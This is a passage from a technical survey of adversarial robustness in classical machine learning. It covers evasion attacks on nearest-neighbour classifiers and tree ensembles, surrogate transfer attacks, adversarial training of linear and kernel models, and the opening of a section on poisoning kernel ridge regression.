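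Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, proved that adding features can make a model less robust. They derived an exact formula for the error under 2-norm attacks when the number of random features N, training points n and input dimensions d all grow in proportion. Without an attack, the error was lowest with infinitely many features. Under weak attacks, with n = 3d and noiseless labels, it was lowest at a finite N larger than n. With n = 100d, the error under weak attacks could rise with N over the whole range. Under strong attacks, the trained model did worse at every N than a model that always predicts zero.

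That last result is less surprising given the size of the perturbation. In their setting, the true function is linear with a weight vector of length one, so a perturbation of length one can change its output by one, which is as much as the output typically varies. Under such a perturbation, even the true function does no better than always predicting zero, and it does worse when the labels are noisy.

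Yadav and colleagues say their experiments call the practical validity of this theory into question, and suggest that it is too pessimistic because it assumes features vary equally in all directions. But the two studies also differ in their models and training. Hassani and Javanmard analyse adversarially trained regression models with normally distributed inputs, while Yadav and colleagues trained image classifiers in the ordinary way. Their datasets have about 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, or roughly 77 training images per input pixel. At ratios of this order, the theory predicts in some cases that extra features do harm under weak attacks even while there are fewer features than training points. The experiments found the opposite trend in that range. This is evidence against applying the theory to classifiers trained in the ordinary way, but the experiments do not test the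 theory in its own setting.

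## Nearest neighbours, decision trees and hidden models

A narrow Gaussian kernel makes a model's score nearly flat in places. The output of a nearest-neighbour classifier or a decision tree is completely flat except where it jumps. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives every input the label of the closest training point, so the label is the same throughout that point's Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other training point. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the first feature is below 0.5, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Inputs that reach the same leaf form a box and get the same output.

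The derivative is zero inside a cell or box and does not exist at a jump. Suppose a tree outputs 1 below 0.5 and −1 from 0.5 upwards. Its slope is zero at both 0 and 0.499, although 0 is 500 times as far from the jump. The usual estimate of the distance, L(x)/‖∇L(x)‖_q, divides by zero at both inputs. An attacker therefore has to search for the jump directly or use gradients from another model.

### Searching the cells around an input

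Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, divide the input space into convex regions P₁, P₂ and so on, each with a single label. The smallest perturbation leads to the closest point in any region with a different label, so its size is

min_i min_{z ∈ Pᵢ} ‖z − x‖,

where i runs over the regions whose label differs from that of x. For one nearest neighbour, Pᵢ contains every point z that is at least as close to the training point xᵢ as to any other training point xⱼ. In the condition ‖z − xᵢ‖₂² ≤ ‖z − xⱼ‖₂², the term ‖z‖₂² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

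2z·(xⱼ − xᵢ) ≤ ‖xⱼ‖₂² − ‖xᵢ‖₂².

This condition is linear in z, so finding the closest point in a cell is a small quadratic program for the 2-norm and a linear program for the infinity-norm. Yang and colleagues used the infinity-norm in their tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed the quadratic version in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*.

Moving an input towards the nearest training point of the other class does not always give the smallest perturbation that changes a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction. Suppose the positive class has training points at 0 and 1.8 on a line, and the negative class has points at 2 and −3. For an input at 0, the nearest negative point is at 2, but the input must move 1.9 to reach that point's cell. It only has to move 1.5 in the other direction to reach the cell of the point at −3.

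Wang and colleagues also derive lower bounds from the dual of each quadratic program, a related problem in which every feasible solution gives a distance that the attacker cannot beat. The simplest bound of this kind keeps a single constraint and measures how far x is from satisfying it:

(‖x − xᵢ‖₂² − ‖x − xⱼ‖₂²) / (2‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂).

In the example, comparing the negative point at 2 with the positive point at 1.8 gives (4 − 3.24)/0.4 = 1.9, which is exact. A search can skip any cell whose lower bound exceeds the smallest perturbation found so far.

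With n training points, the exact attack on a one-nearest-neighbour classifier solves at most n optimisation problems, each with n − 1 constraints. The number of problems rises steeply when k neighbours vote, because every set of k training points can have its own region. For 1,000 training points and k = 3, there are 166 million such sets. Yang and colleagues therefore search only the regions around nearby training points of the other class, 50 of them in their tests with three neighbours. This faster attack may miss the smallest perturbation. It also has to check the label of each region, since a training point's neighbours can outvote it.

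They tested their attacks on nine two-class datasets with features scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the infinity-norm of the perturbations found against a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, averaged across 100 correctly classified inputs. They first compressed the images to 25 principal components, so these distances do not measure changes in pixel brightness.

| Dataset | Exact search | Approximate search | Step towards nearest opposite point | Queries only | Smooth surrogate |
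|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.165 |
| Half moons (artificial) | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.102 |
| MNIST, ones and sevens | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.262 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 and 6 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.187 |

The attack in the last column runs PGD on a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour rule. Across the nine datasets, its perturbations were 1.5 to 6.4 times as large as necessary. A tester who relied on it would have overstated the classifier's robustness by the same factor.

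### Exact search in tree ensembles

For a single decision tree, the attacker can check every leaf. To find the closest point in a leaf's box, the attacker moves each feature that lies outside its permitted interval to the nearer end of that interval. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, an attack that could only query the tree found perturbations 1.3 to 2 times as large as those from this exact search.

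Most applications use ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains its trees separately on random samples of the data, while boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. An ensemble's output is constant across inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree, so 100 trees with 16 leaves each can have up to 16¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10¹²⁰. Many of these combinations are impossible because their tests contradict each other, but there are still too many to list. For random forests, the approximate search found smaller perturbations than the query attack on only five of the nine datasets.

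Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, avoid the list by writing the attack as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has the following parts:

- A variable for each distinct test, equal to 1 if the perturbed input passes and 0 if it fails. Constraints keep tests on the same feature consistent, so an input below 1 must also be below 2.
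- A variable for each leaf. Constraints allow exactly one active leaf per tree and match it to the test results.
- A constraint that the values of the active leaves add up to a score on the other side of the threshold.
- An objective that measures the distance from x. The distance depends only on the interval into which each feature falls, so it is a weighted sum of the test variables, or for the infinity-norm the largest of several such sums.

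In their small example, a tree first tests whether x₁ < 2. If so, it tests whether x₁ < 1 and outputs −2 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Otherwise it tests whether x₂ < 1 and outputs −1 or 2. The input (0, 3) scores −2. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the tests x₁ < 2, x₁ < 1 and x₂ < 1, the squared 2-norm of the perturbation is

4 − 3p₁ − p₂ + 4p₃.

The best solution is p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 0. It raises x₁ to 1, changes the score to 1 and has a squared length of 1.

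The difficulty comes from combining trees. Even deciding whether an ensemble gives at least one input a positive score is NP-complete. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by translating satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, into trees. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and minus the number of clauses if it fails. A single failed clause makes the total negative, so an input gets a positive score exactly when it satisfies every clause.

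Finding the smallest perturbations was much easier for ensembles trained in the ordinary way. On handwritten twos and sixes, the Gurobi solver found them for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest of 80. However, after Kantchelian and colleagues trained another boosted ensemble on evading examples, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core computer.

They also developed a faster, approximate attack that repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the score furthest towards the other class. It resembles the 1-norm attack on a differentiable model, which changes the input with the steepest slope, but it compares the effects of whole jumps instead of slopes. To find the best change, it visits each node of the ensemble at most once and stops following a branch once reaching it would require changing two features.

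Both tree ensembles were very accurate, with test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%, compared with 1.5% for linear classifiers. But on 100 test images, they could be fooled with smaller perturbations than any other type of model, whether Kantchelian and colleagues counted the changed pixels or used the 1-norm, 2-norm or infinity-norm. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel seemed the hardest to fool, but gradient descent found only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation for the SVM and the neural network, while the solver found the true minimum for the trees and linear models. Given the SVM's kernel precision of 0.04, part of its advantage may be gradient masking. The comparison between trees and linear models does not have this problem, because the solver's results are exact for both.

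### Recent work on trees and tables

Attacks that estimate gradients from small changes can make trees look secure. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) examines random forests and XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, on cybersecurity data. It describes the ZOO attack, which estimates slopes from small differences in the output, as degenerate on such models. One ensemble kept 97.7% accuracy under ZOO, but only 92.8% after retraining on examples from Square Attack, which tries larger random changes. The paper attributes this drop to a smoother gradient surface, but a retrained tree ensemble still has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A likelier explanation is that some thresholds now lie closer to the inputs, where ZOO's small changes can cross them.

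Tabular data adds restrictions that image attacks ignore. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists sparse data, mixed feature types and rules that an output may only rise or only fall as a feature increases, and adds that certified guarantees often scale poorly to tables with many features. Some restrictions are easy to include in the integer program. For example, if a category is stored as K binary features, a single linear constraint on the test variables ensures that exactly one feature equals 1. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) instead presents attacks on structured data that use only the model's decisions.

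### Borrowing gradients from a surrogate

The exact searches require the target's training points or its trees. An attacker without them can train a differentiable surrogate, compute a perturbation for it and apply the same perturbation to the target. Biggio and colleagues attacked their PDF malware detectors using a surrogate of the same type as the target, trained on a fifth as many files. Labelling those files with their true classes worked about as well as using the labels the target assigned.

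Han and Rubinstein measured transfer between five SVMs with Gaussian kernels, each trained on a different set of 10,000 MNIST digits. Perturbations from their quotient attack on one SVM fooled the others on 65.0% to 72.4% of the images. Between linear SVMs, the rate was 54% to 71%. Perturbations from the Gaussian SVMs also fooled a neural network with Gaussian hidden units on 61.3% to 69.1% of the images.

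These rates depend on continuing past the surrogate's boundary. Only 7% to 11% of the images fooled the target SVM before they fooled the surrogate, so the attack kept changing the images in the same general direction after the surrogate's label had changed. The changes could also be large. Over the 15 steps, the most strongly changed pixel could move by about 80% of the brightness range or more. The rates therefore show that the direction often transfers, but not that a barely visible perturbation would.

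### Gradient size and alignment

The first-order approximation also explains when transfer should work. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, apply it to the target's loss ℓ, while the attacker follows the gradient of the surrogate's loss ℓ̂. Under a 2-norm budget ε, the attacker chooses η = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖₂. The target's loss then rises by approximately

η·∇ℓ = ε‖∇ℓ‖₂ cos θ,

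where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The factor ε‖∇ℓ‖₂ is the rise that an attacker with full knowledge of the target would achieve. The cosine, or gradient alignment, is the share of it that survives the transfer.

The effect of a mismatch between the surrogate's gradient and the target's depends on the norm. Suppose the target's gradient is (3, −4) and the surrogate's is (4, −3). Under the 2-norm, the transferred attack achieves 96% of the best possible rise. Under the infinity-norm it achieves 100%, because it uses only the signs of the gradient, and these agree. Under the 1-norm it achieves 75%, because it changes only the first input, where the surrogate is steepest, while the target is steepest in the second.

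Demontis and colleagues add a third influence, the variability of the surrogate's loss, measured by its variance when the surrogate is retrained on different samples from the same source. If this variance is high, the attacker may find a peak in the surrogate's loss that the target's loss does not have.

They tested the account on handwritten eights and nines, using 5,900 images to train each target and a separate 5,900 for its surrogate. The surrogates were linear SVMs, ridge and logistic classifiers, SVMs with Gaussian kernels, and neural networks. Each came in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. The targets also included random forests. The main results were as follows:

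- Within each type of model, strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Gradient size did not rank different types correctly: the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.
- Strongly regularised surrogates produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data.
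- Surrogates with better-aligned gradients produced perturbations more like those computed on the target, and came closer to the error rate of an attack with full knowledge.

Tests on Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app, gave broadly similar results. For an attacker who cannot inspect the target, the practical advice is to use a smooth surrogate and push the perturbation well past the surrogate's boundary. Such an attacker cannot use alignment to choose the surrogate, because calculating it requires the target's gradient.

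The formula does not fit random forests, because their gradient is zero and so the predicted rise in loss is zero, yet small perturbations computed on most of the surrogates fooled them on the digits. Demontis and colleagues traced this to the trees' thresholds. One node separated eights from nines by whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A 2-norm attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross some threshold on each path through the trees.

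The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the 1-norm attack changed only a few features and so missed most of the trees. This is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because a surrogate's gradient does not show which features the forest tests. The exact search of Kantchelian and colleagues does, and on digits it fooled forests with small 1-norm perturbations as well, but nobody ran such a search on the malware forests in this study.

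### Neural networks approximated by kernels

A surrogate usually has to be trained, but for very wide neural networks theory provides one in advance. It uses a first-order approximation in the network's parameters w, not in its input:

f(x; w + Δ) ≈ f(x; w) + Δ·∇_w f(x; w).

The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x)·∇_w f(x′) measures how similarly a small change in the parameters affects the outputs for two inputs. In an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps, this kernel stays constant throughout training. With the squared error as its loss, the fully trained network then becomes, on average over its random starting weights, an ordinary kernel model:

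f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢΘ(x, xᵢ),

with weights αᵢ that make it fit every training label exactly.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use the gradient of this kernel model to attack the network. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the infinity-norm perturbation is

η = −εy sign(Σᵢ αᵢ∇Θ(x, xᵢ)).

The attacker does not need the network's weights. For the two-layer networks in the experiments, the kernel is Θ(x, x′) = x·x′(π − θ)/(2π), where θ is now the angle between the two inputs in radians.

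The networks had 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units and were trained on MNIST and on the cars and aeroplanes of CIFAR-10. Throughout training, the gradients of the network's loss pointed in nearly the same direction as the kernel's. Perturbations computed from the kernel lowered the network's accuracy about as much as its own FGSM perturbations did, and eventually drove it to 0%. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.3 is large enough for even a rough attack to succeed on an undefended digit classifier, so the agreement between gradients is better evidence that the kernel is a good surrogate than the final accuracy on MNIST.

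Tsilivis and Kempe's attack requires the target's architecture and training data, and fitting the αᵢ means solving a system of equations as large as the training set, although they call the attack "training-free". Demontis and colleagues needed only separate data from a similar source. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reports that tangent-kernel perturbations perform almost as well as PGD and transfer strongly between types of model. The transfer experiments support a weaker claim, since they compared the kernel attack with one-step FGSM and tested each kernel only on networks of the matching architecture.

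Tsilivis and Kempe split each kernel model into parts, one for every eigenvector of the matrix of kernel values between training points. The parts with the largest eigenvalues looked similar across kernels for fully connected and convolutional networks. The formulas for the kernels of fully connected networks with different depths are also closely related. This shared structure is some indirect evidence that perturbations could transfer between architectures, but the experiments did not measure such transfer.

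Networks in ordinary use are a harder target because their kernels change during training. In the convolutional networks that Tsilivis and Kempe trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the kernel changed most early in training, so one computed from the initial weights would soon be out of date. An attacker could instead compute the kernel of a trained network, but without access to the target, they would first have to train a similar network.

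## Training against worst-case perturbations

A defender can use the attacker's formulas to fit a model. In adversarial training, the inner problem is to find, for each training input, the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to choose the parameters that minimize the resulting loss. For a neural network, the defender has to search for the perturbation with an attack such as PGD, which may miss the true maximum. The closed-form attack on a linear model gives the exact maximum, so only the outer problem remains.

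In linear regression without an intercept, let rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ be the error on training point i. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst squared errors:

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖_q)².

Multiplying out the square gives

mean(rᵢ²) + 2ε‖w‖_q mean(|rᵢ|) + ε²‖w‖_q².

The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the other two penalise large weights. Under infinity-norm attacks, the penalty depends on ‖w‖₁, as in the lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero. Under 2-norm attacks, it depends on ‖w‖₂, as in ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂². In the lasso and ridge regression, the analyst fixes λ in advance, but in adversarial training the middle term also contains the average error, so the penalty is stronger when the model fits badly.

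For a classifier with labels y = 1 and y = −1, let m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model classifies x correctly. If the loss ℓ falls as m rises, its worst-case value is ℓ(m − ε‖w‖_q). The norm is now inside the loss, so unlike an ordinary penalty on the weights, its effect depends on how well the model classifies each point. For example, with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which SVMs use, and ε‖w‖_q = 0.5, the worst-case attack raises the loss of a point with m = 0.8 from 0.2 to 0.7, but a point with m = 3 has zero loss either way.

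### Support vector machines and a shared budget

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that an ordinary penalty can also be an exact worst case, but for a different attacker. Suppose an imaginary attacker can perturb all the training inputs, subject to a single limit on the total:

Σᵢ ‖ηᵢ‖_p ≤ c.

If no linear classifier separates the training data without error, the worst total hinge loss is exactly

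Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖_q.

The proof uses the fact that at least one training point is on the wrong side of the boundary and so has positive hinge loss. An attacker who uses the whole budget on that point lowers its m by c‖w‖_q and raises the loss by the same amount. No other attack does better, because the hinge loss never rises faster than m falls, and the total decrease in m across all points cannot exceed c‖w‖_q. An attacker who can move only one point can therefore raise the loss as much as one who can divide the budget among many.

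The condition on the data is necessary. For example, if the training set is a single point with m = 3, the budget is 1, and the weight vector has size 1, then the worst-case hinge loss is 0 but the penalised loss is 1.

The usual SVM penalises ‖w‖₂² instead of ‖w‖₂. Varying the coefficient gives the same set of nonzero solutions under either penalty, but the coefficient that produces a given solution differs. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) points out that the equivalence gives the SVM's tuning parameter a new meaning, as the size of the perturbation that the classifier is fitted to withstand.

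That size is a total over the training set. With 1,000 training points and c = 10, the attacker can move one point by 10 or every point by 0.01. Earlier work on robust classification had given each point its own budget, which Xu and colleagues considered too cautious because it lets the attacker move every point in the worst direction at once. They were mainly interested in ordinary prediction, where test data resemble a slightly disturbed copy of the training data, and used the equivalence to prove that SVMs approach the best possible error as the training set grows. In an evasion attack, however, each test input gets the full budget, so the theorem does not show that a regularised SVM resists evasion. To cover a budget of ε for every training point, c would have to be as large as nε, which would make the penalty too strong when points lie well beyond the margin.

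### Where adversarial regression matches lasso and ridge

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* compares the regression objective with lasso and ridge over the whole range of budgets. It proves that the solutions coincide under three conditions:

- Every output yᵢ is positive or zero.
- Every feature has a mean of zero in the training data.
- The weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed the true output, which holds if ‖w‖_q is at most the smallest value of yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖_p.

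Under these conditions, every error rᵢ is positive or zero, so the average absolute error is the average of yᵢ − w·xᵢ. The features average to zero, which leaves the average output ȳ. The objective becomes

mean(rᵢ²) + 2εȳ‖w‖_q + ε²‖w‖_q².

The penalty now depends only on the norm of w. Infinity-norm training therefore gives the same weights as the lasso for some λ, and 2-norm training gives the same weights as ridge regression for some λ, although no simple formula converts ε into λ. When the conditions fail, the solutions are only similar, and the proof that they approximately agree assumes that the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, infinity-norm training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights across a wide range of budgets.

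The methods differ most at very small and very large budgets. A single training point with y = 1 and ‖x‖₂ = 1 is enough to see this. The best weight vector is a multiple of x, so let w = ax. Under 2-norm attacks, the worst absolute error for a between 0 and 1 is

1 − a + εa.

If ε is below 1, this falls as a rises, so the solution is a = 1, an exact fit. If ε is above 1, the solution is a = 0. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows and never reaches zero. With ε = 0.5, adversarial training still gives a = 1, while ridge with λ = 0.5 gives a = 0.67.

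Larger datasets have similar thresholds. The solution is zero if and only if ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖_p/‖y‖₁, where X has one training input per row and y contains the outputs. When there are more features than training points, the exact fit with the smallest dual norm is the solution for ε up to a second threshold, 1/(n‖α‖∞), where α maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖_p ≤ 1. In simulations with 60 training points and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero as ε fell to this threshold, while the errors of lasso and ridge approached zero gradually.

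Adversarial training has a practical advantage over the lasso when the amount of noise in the outputs is unknown. If the noise doubles, the λ required by the standard error bound for the lasso also doubles. In infinity-norm adversarial training, the average error already multiplies the penalty, so the same ε still works. The square-root lasso, which uses the root of the mean squared error as its loss, has the same advantage. It corresponds to an attack with a separate budget for each feature, shared across all training points, whereas adversarial training has a separate budget for each training point, shared across all features.

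On genetic data from wheat, a model trained with a perturbation budget calculated without knowing the noise level predicted about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation. But a budget chosen for accuracy on unperturbed data shrinks as the training set grows, while a real attacker's budget does not shrink. Even when the goal was robustness, the training budget that worked best in the experiments did not always match the attack's budget at test time.

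### Perturbing the features of a kernel model

For a kernel model, the outer problem of choosing the weights remains convex, since f is linear in its weights for any fixed perturbation, but the inner problem of finding the worst perturbation generally has no closed-form solution. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore train against perturbations of length up to δ in feature space, minimising the average of the worst squared error, (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

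The absolute value and the norm are awkward to minimise inside one square. Ribeiro and colleagues separate them with an identity for positive numbers a and b:

(a + b)² = min over 0 < s < 1 of a²/s + b²/(1 − s).

The minimum is at s = a/(a + b). (The paper prints the reciprocal, which would put s above 1.) With a = |rᵢ| and b = δ‖f‖, the objective becomes a weighted sum of squared errors plus a multiple of ‖f‖², which is kernel ridge regression. The algorithm repeats two steps:

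1. Fit a kernel ridge regression with the current weight vᵢ on each squared error and the current coefficient λ on ‖f‖².
2. Set vᵢ = 1 + δ‖f‖/|rᵢ| and λ = δ² + δ mean(|rᵢ|)/‖f‖.

Suppose δ = 0.1, ‖f‖ = 2 and two training points have errors of 0.1 and 1. Their new weights are 3 and 1.2, and λ is 0.0375. The point the model already fits well gets more weight, which pushes its error towards zero. A small added constant keeps the weights finite if an error reaches zero. Each fit takes about n³ operations, and the algorithm usually needs only a few fits.

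As in linear regression, λ rises with the average error. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose a default δ proportional to 1/√n, without tuning it to the noise level. Their error bound for this default grows linearly with the noise level, while the bound for kernel ridge with an untuned λ grows quadratically. On several regression datasets, the default predicted unperturbed data at least as well as kernel ridge with a cross-validated λ.

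They tested robustness on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish from body measurements. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | 2-norm attack, ε = 0.1 | Infinity-norm attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
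| Feature perturbations, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, 2-norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input perturbations, infinity-norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default δ raised R² under the infinity-norm attack from −0.16 to 0.13 without lowering R² in the absence of an attack. Increasing δ to 0.1 raised R² under attack to 0.30 but lowered R² without an attack from 0.57 to 0.38, which is worthwhile only if strong attacks are common.

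The last two rows are surprising, because training on input perturbations should suit these tests best. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature version is easier to optimise. The training budget for the input version is 0.1 in their table but 0.05 in their text. If it was 0.1, the infinity-norm model did worse than a constant prediction, which no perturbation can change, on the attack it was trained against. Training probably stopped far from the best solution, so the comparison is weak evidence of how robust a well-optimised input version would be.

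The feature version's guarantee covers smaller input budgets than the paper's table gives, because the proof for distance-based kernels omits the square on δ. The proof for the polynomial kernel includes it. With γ = 1, δ = 0.01 covers a 2-norm budget of only 0.007 for a Gaussian kernel, and δ = 0.1 covers a 1-norm budget of only 0.005 for a Laplacian kernel. Training can still help beyond the guaranteed budget, because a smaller ‖f‖ limits how fast the model's output can change at every input.

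### Penalising slopes at the training points

Yadav and colleagues keep the perturbation in input space and approximate its effect. To first order, an attack with budget ε raises the loss on training point i by ε|ℓ′|‖∇f(xᵢ)‖_q, where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Adding this to the loss gives the objective

Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ)) + ε|ℓ′(f(xᵢ))| ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖_q] + (λ/2)‖f‖².

The solution is no longer a weighted sum of kernel values alone. The objective depends on the slopes of f at the training points as well as its values there, so the solution also needs derivatives of the kernel:

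f(x) = Σᵢ [αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ·∇₂K(x, xᵢ)].

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the kernel's second input, and βᵢ is a vector with one entry per input feature. Adding a component to f that is perpendicular to all these functions in feature space would increase ‖f‖ without changing the values or slopes at the training points. For a Gaussian kernel, the new term is 2γβᵢ·(x − xᵢ)K(x, xᵢ). It is zero at xᵢ, so it can change the slope there without changing the score.

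A model with d inputs thus needs n(d + 1) coefficients instead of n. The kernel must also be twice differentiable. This excludes the Laplacian kernel, which did well in several of the tests on normally trained models.

With two classes, the objective is still not convex, because ℓ′ and ∇f both depend on f. Yadav and colleagues replace |ℓ′| with its largest possible value, which is 1 for the logistic loss. The result is convex and never smaller than the first-order loss, but it can be much larger for points that the model classifies confidently. At m = 5, |ℓ′| is 0.0067, so the replacement makes the penalty about 150 times as large. For a linear model, ∇f equals w everywhere, and the penalty becomes nε‖w‖_q, which is the SVM penalty of Xu and colleagues with c = nε.

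For infinity-norm attacks, the training algorithm keeps a running perturbation for every training point. It moves each perturbation along the current gradient and clips its entries to [−ε, ε], much like PGD. It also subtracts a multiple of the perturbation from βᵢ, so the attack directions become part of the model.

With C classes, each βᵢ is a matrix with d rows and C columns. For Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each and ten classes, the model would need 471 million coefficients. Yadav and colleagues prove that the first-order objective has a solution in which each βᵢ is the product of one column vector and one row vector, a matrix of rank one. This reduces the number of coefficients to 48 million. But matrices of rank one do not form a convex set, since the average of two of them usually has rank two. The algorithm therefore takes ordinary gradient steps and,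 after every one or two passes through the training data, replaces each βᵢ with an approximately nearest matrix of rank one, but it may not reach the best solution.

### What the slope penalty achieved

Yadav and colleagues used the method to train kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel. Judged by their estimates of each image's distance to the decision boundary, this model was the most robust on all three of their main datasets, ahead of the normally trained kernel machines and the adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST, its accuracy was 88.4% without an attack and 66.6% under PGD at the largest budget in their comparison with SPSA. It was the least accurate of all the models on unperturbed Fashion-MNIST images.

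On Fashion-MNIST, training the ten-class version took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for adversarial training of LeNet-5. A two-class version took 15 minutes.

Gradient masking is a greater concern here than with ordinary training, because the penalty directly reduces the slopes at the training points. The two-point model with γ = 1 shows what can go wrong. Its slope is −0.073 at both training points. Add the kernel-derivative terms

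0.042 [2xK(x, 0) + 2(x − 2)K(x, 2)],

and both slopes become zero. The gradient penalty therefore vanishes, but the boundary is still at x = 1, and the slope there steepens from −1.47 to −1.53. The penalty on ‖f‖² discourages such solutions, but its coefficient was only 0.0001 in the ten-class experiments.

Gradients need not vanish on test images, since the model was not trained on them, and PGD did find more errors as the budget grew. SPSA was again weaker than PGD, leaving 77.2% accuracy on KMNIST at the largest budget. But SPSA is, as before, ineffective where scores are flat, so a label-only attack would better test how much of the gain is real.

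### Comparing the two kernel methods

The two approximations err in different ways. The table compares the largest drop in the score that each predicts for a given budget, using the original two-point model with γ = 1.

| Input x | Budget ε | True largest drop | First-order estimate | Feature-space bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.110 | 0.198 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.037 | 0.932 |

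For the small budget, the first-order estimate is close and the feature-space bound is about 70% too high. For the larger budget at the flat top of the kernel, the estimate is only an eighth of the true drop, while the bound is three times the true drop. The bound is never too low, but it includes many moves in feature space that no input can produce. Training against it may therefore reduce accuracy to stop impossible attacks.

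| | Feature perturbations | Slope penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Regression | Classification |
| Attack norm | Set by the kernel | Any p-norm |
| Kernels | Any | Twice differentiable |
| Coefficients | n | n(d + 1) for two classes |
| Computation | A few kernel ridge fits | 15 minutes for two classes, 24 hours for ten |
| Guarantee | Covers every input perturbation that moves φ(x) by at most δ | None for a finite budget |

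Yadav and colleagues call their objective an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is true for linear models. For kernel models, it bounds only the first-order approximation, which can miss most of the damage, as it does at x = 0. They could add a guarantee after training by using their formula for the extended model to calculate ‖f‖, then applying the RKHS-norm bound to each test image. The feature-perturbation method is designed to make ‖f‖ small, so it should do better by that measure. The slope penalty is better when the attack norm matters and the budget is small compared with the distance over which the kernel's slope changes. The published experiments do not show which method gives more robustness for the same loss of accuracy, because one set covers regression on tabular data and the other covers image classification.

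## Perturbing the training data instead of the input

A poisoning attacker perturbs the training data to make the model worse, unlike a defender using adversarial training, who perturbs the training inputs to make it more robust. The attacker now differentiates the whole learning procedure, a function that takes a training set and returns a model and its predictions. Kernel ridge regression has a formula for this function, but most learners don't.

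### Exact answers for kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression without a constant term minimises Σᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖². Its prediction at an input x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K contains the kernel values between training points, k(x) contains those between x and each training point, and y contains the labels. The prediction is linear in the labels. Raising the i-th label by 1 raises it by the i-th entry of k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹, whatever the labels are. If s is this vector of sensitivities, an attacker who perturbs the labels by a vector with p-norm at most ε can change the prediction by exactly ε‖s‖_q. This is the formula for evading a linear model, with s in place of the weights.

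Removing a training point also has an exact effect. The leverage hᵢᵢ is the amount by which the prediction at xᵢ rises when the label yᵢ rises by 1, and it equals the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + λI)⁻¹. If the model's error on point i is rᵢ, its error there after retraining without the point is

rᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ).

*Ridge Regularization* (2020) gives a short proof for ordinary ridge regression. Fit the model without point i and call its prediction there y*. Then put the point back with y* as its label. The model already fits this point without error, so it is still the best fit. The full training set with this one label changed therefore gives the prediction y*, and linearity in the labels means that

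y* = f(xᵢ) + hᵢᵢ(y* − yᵢ).

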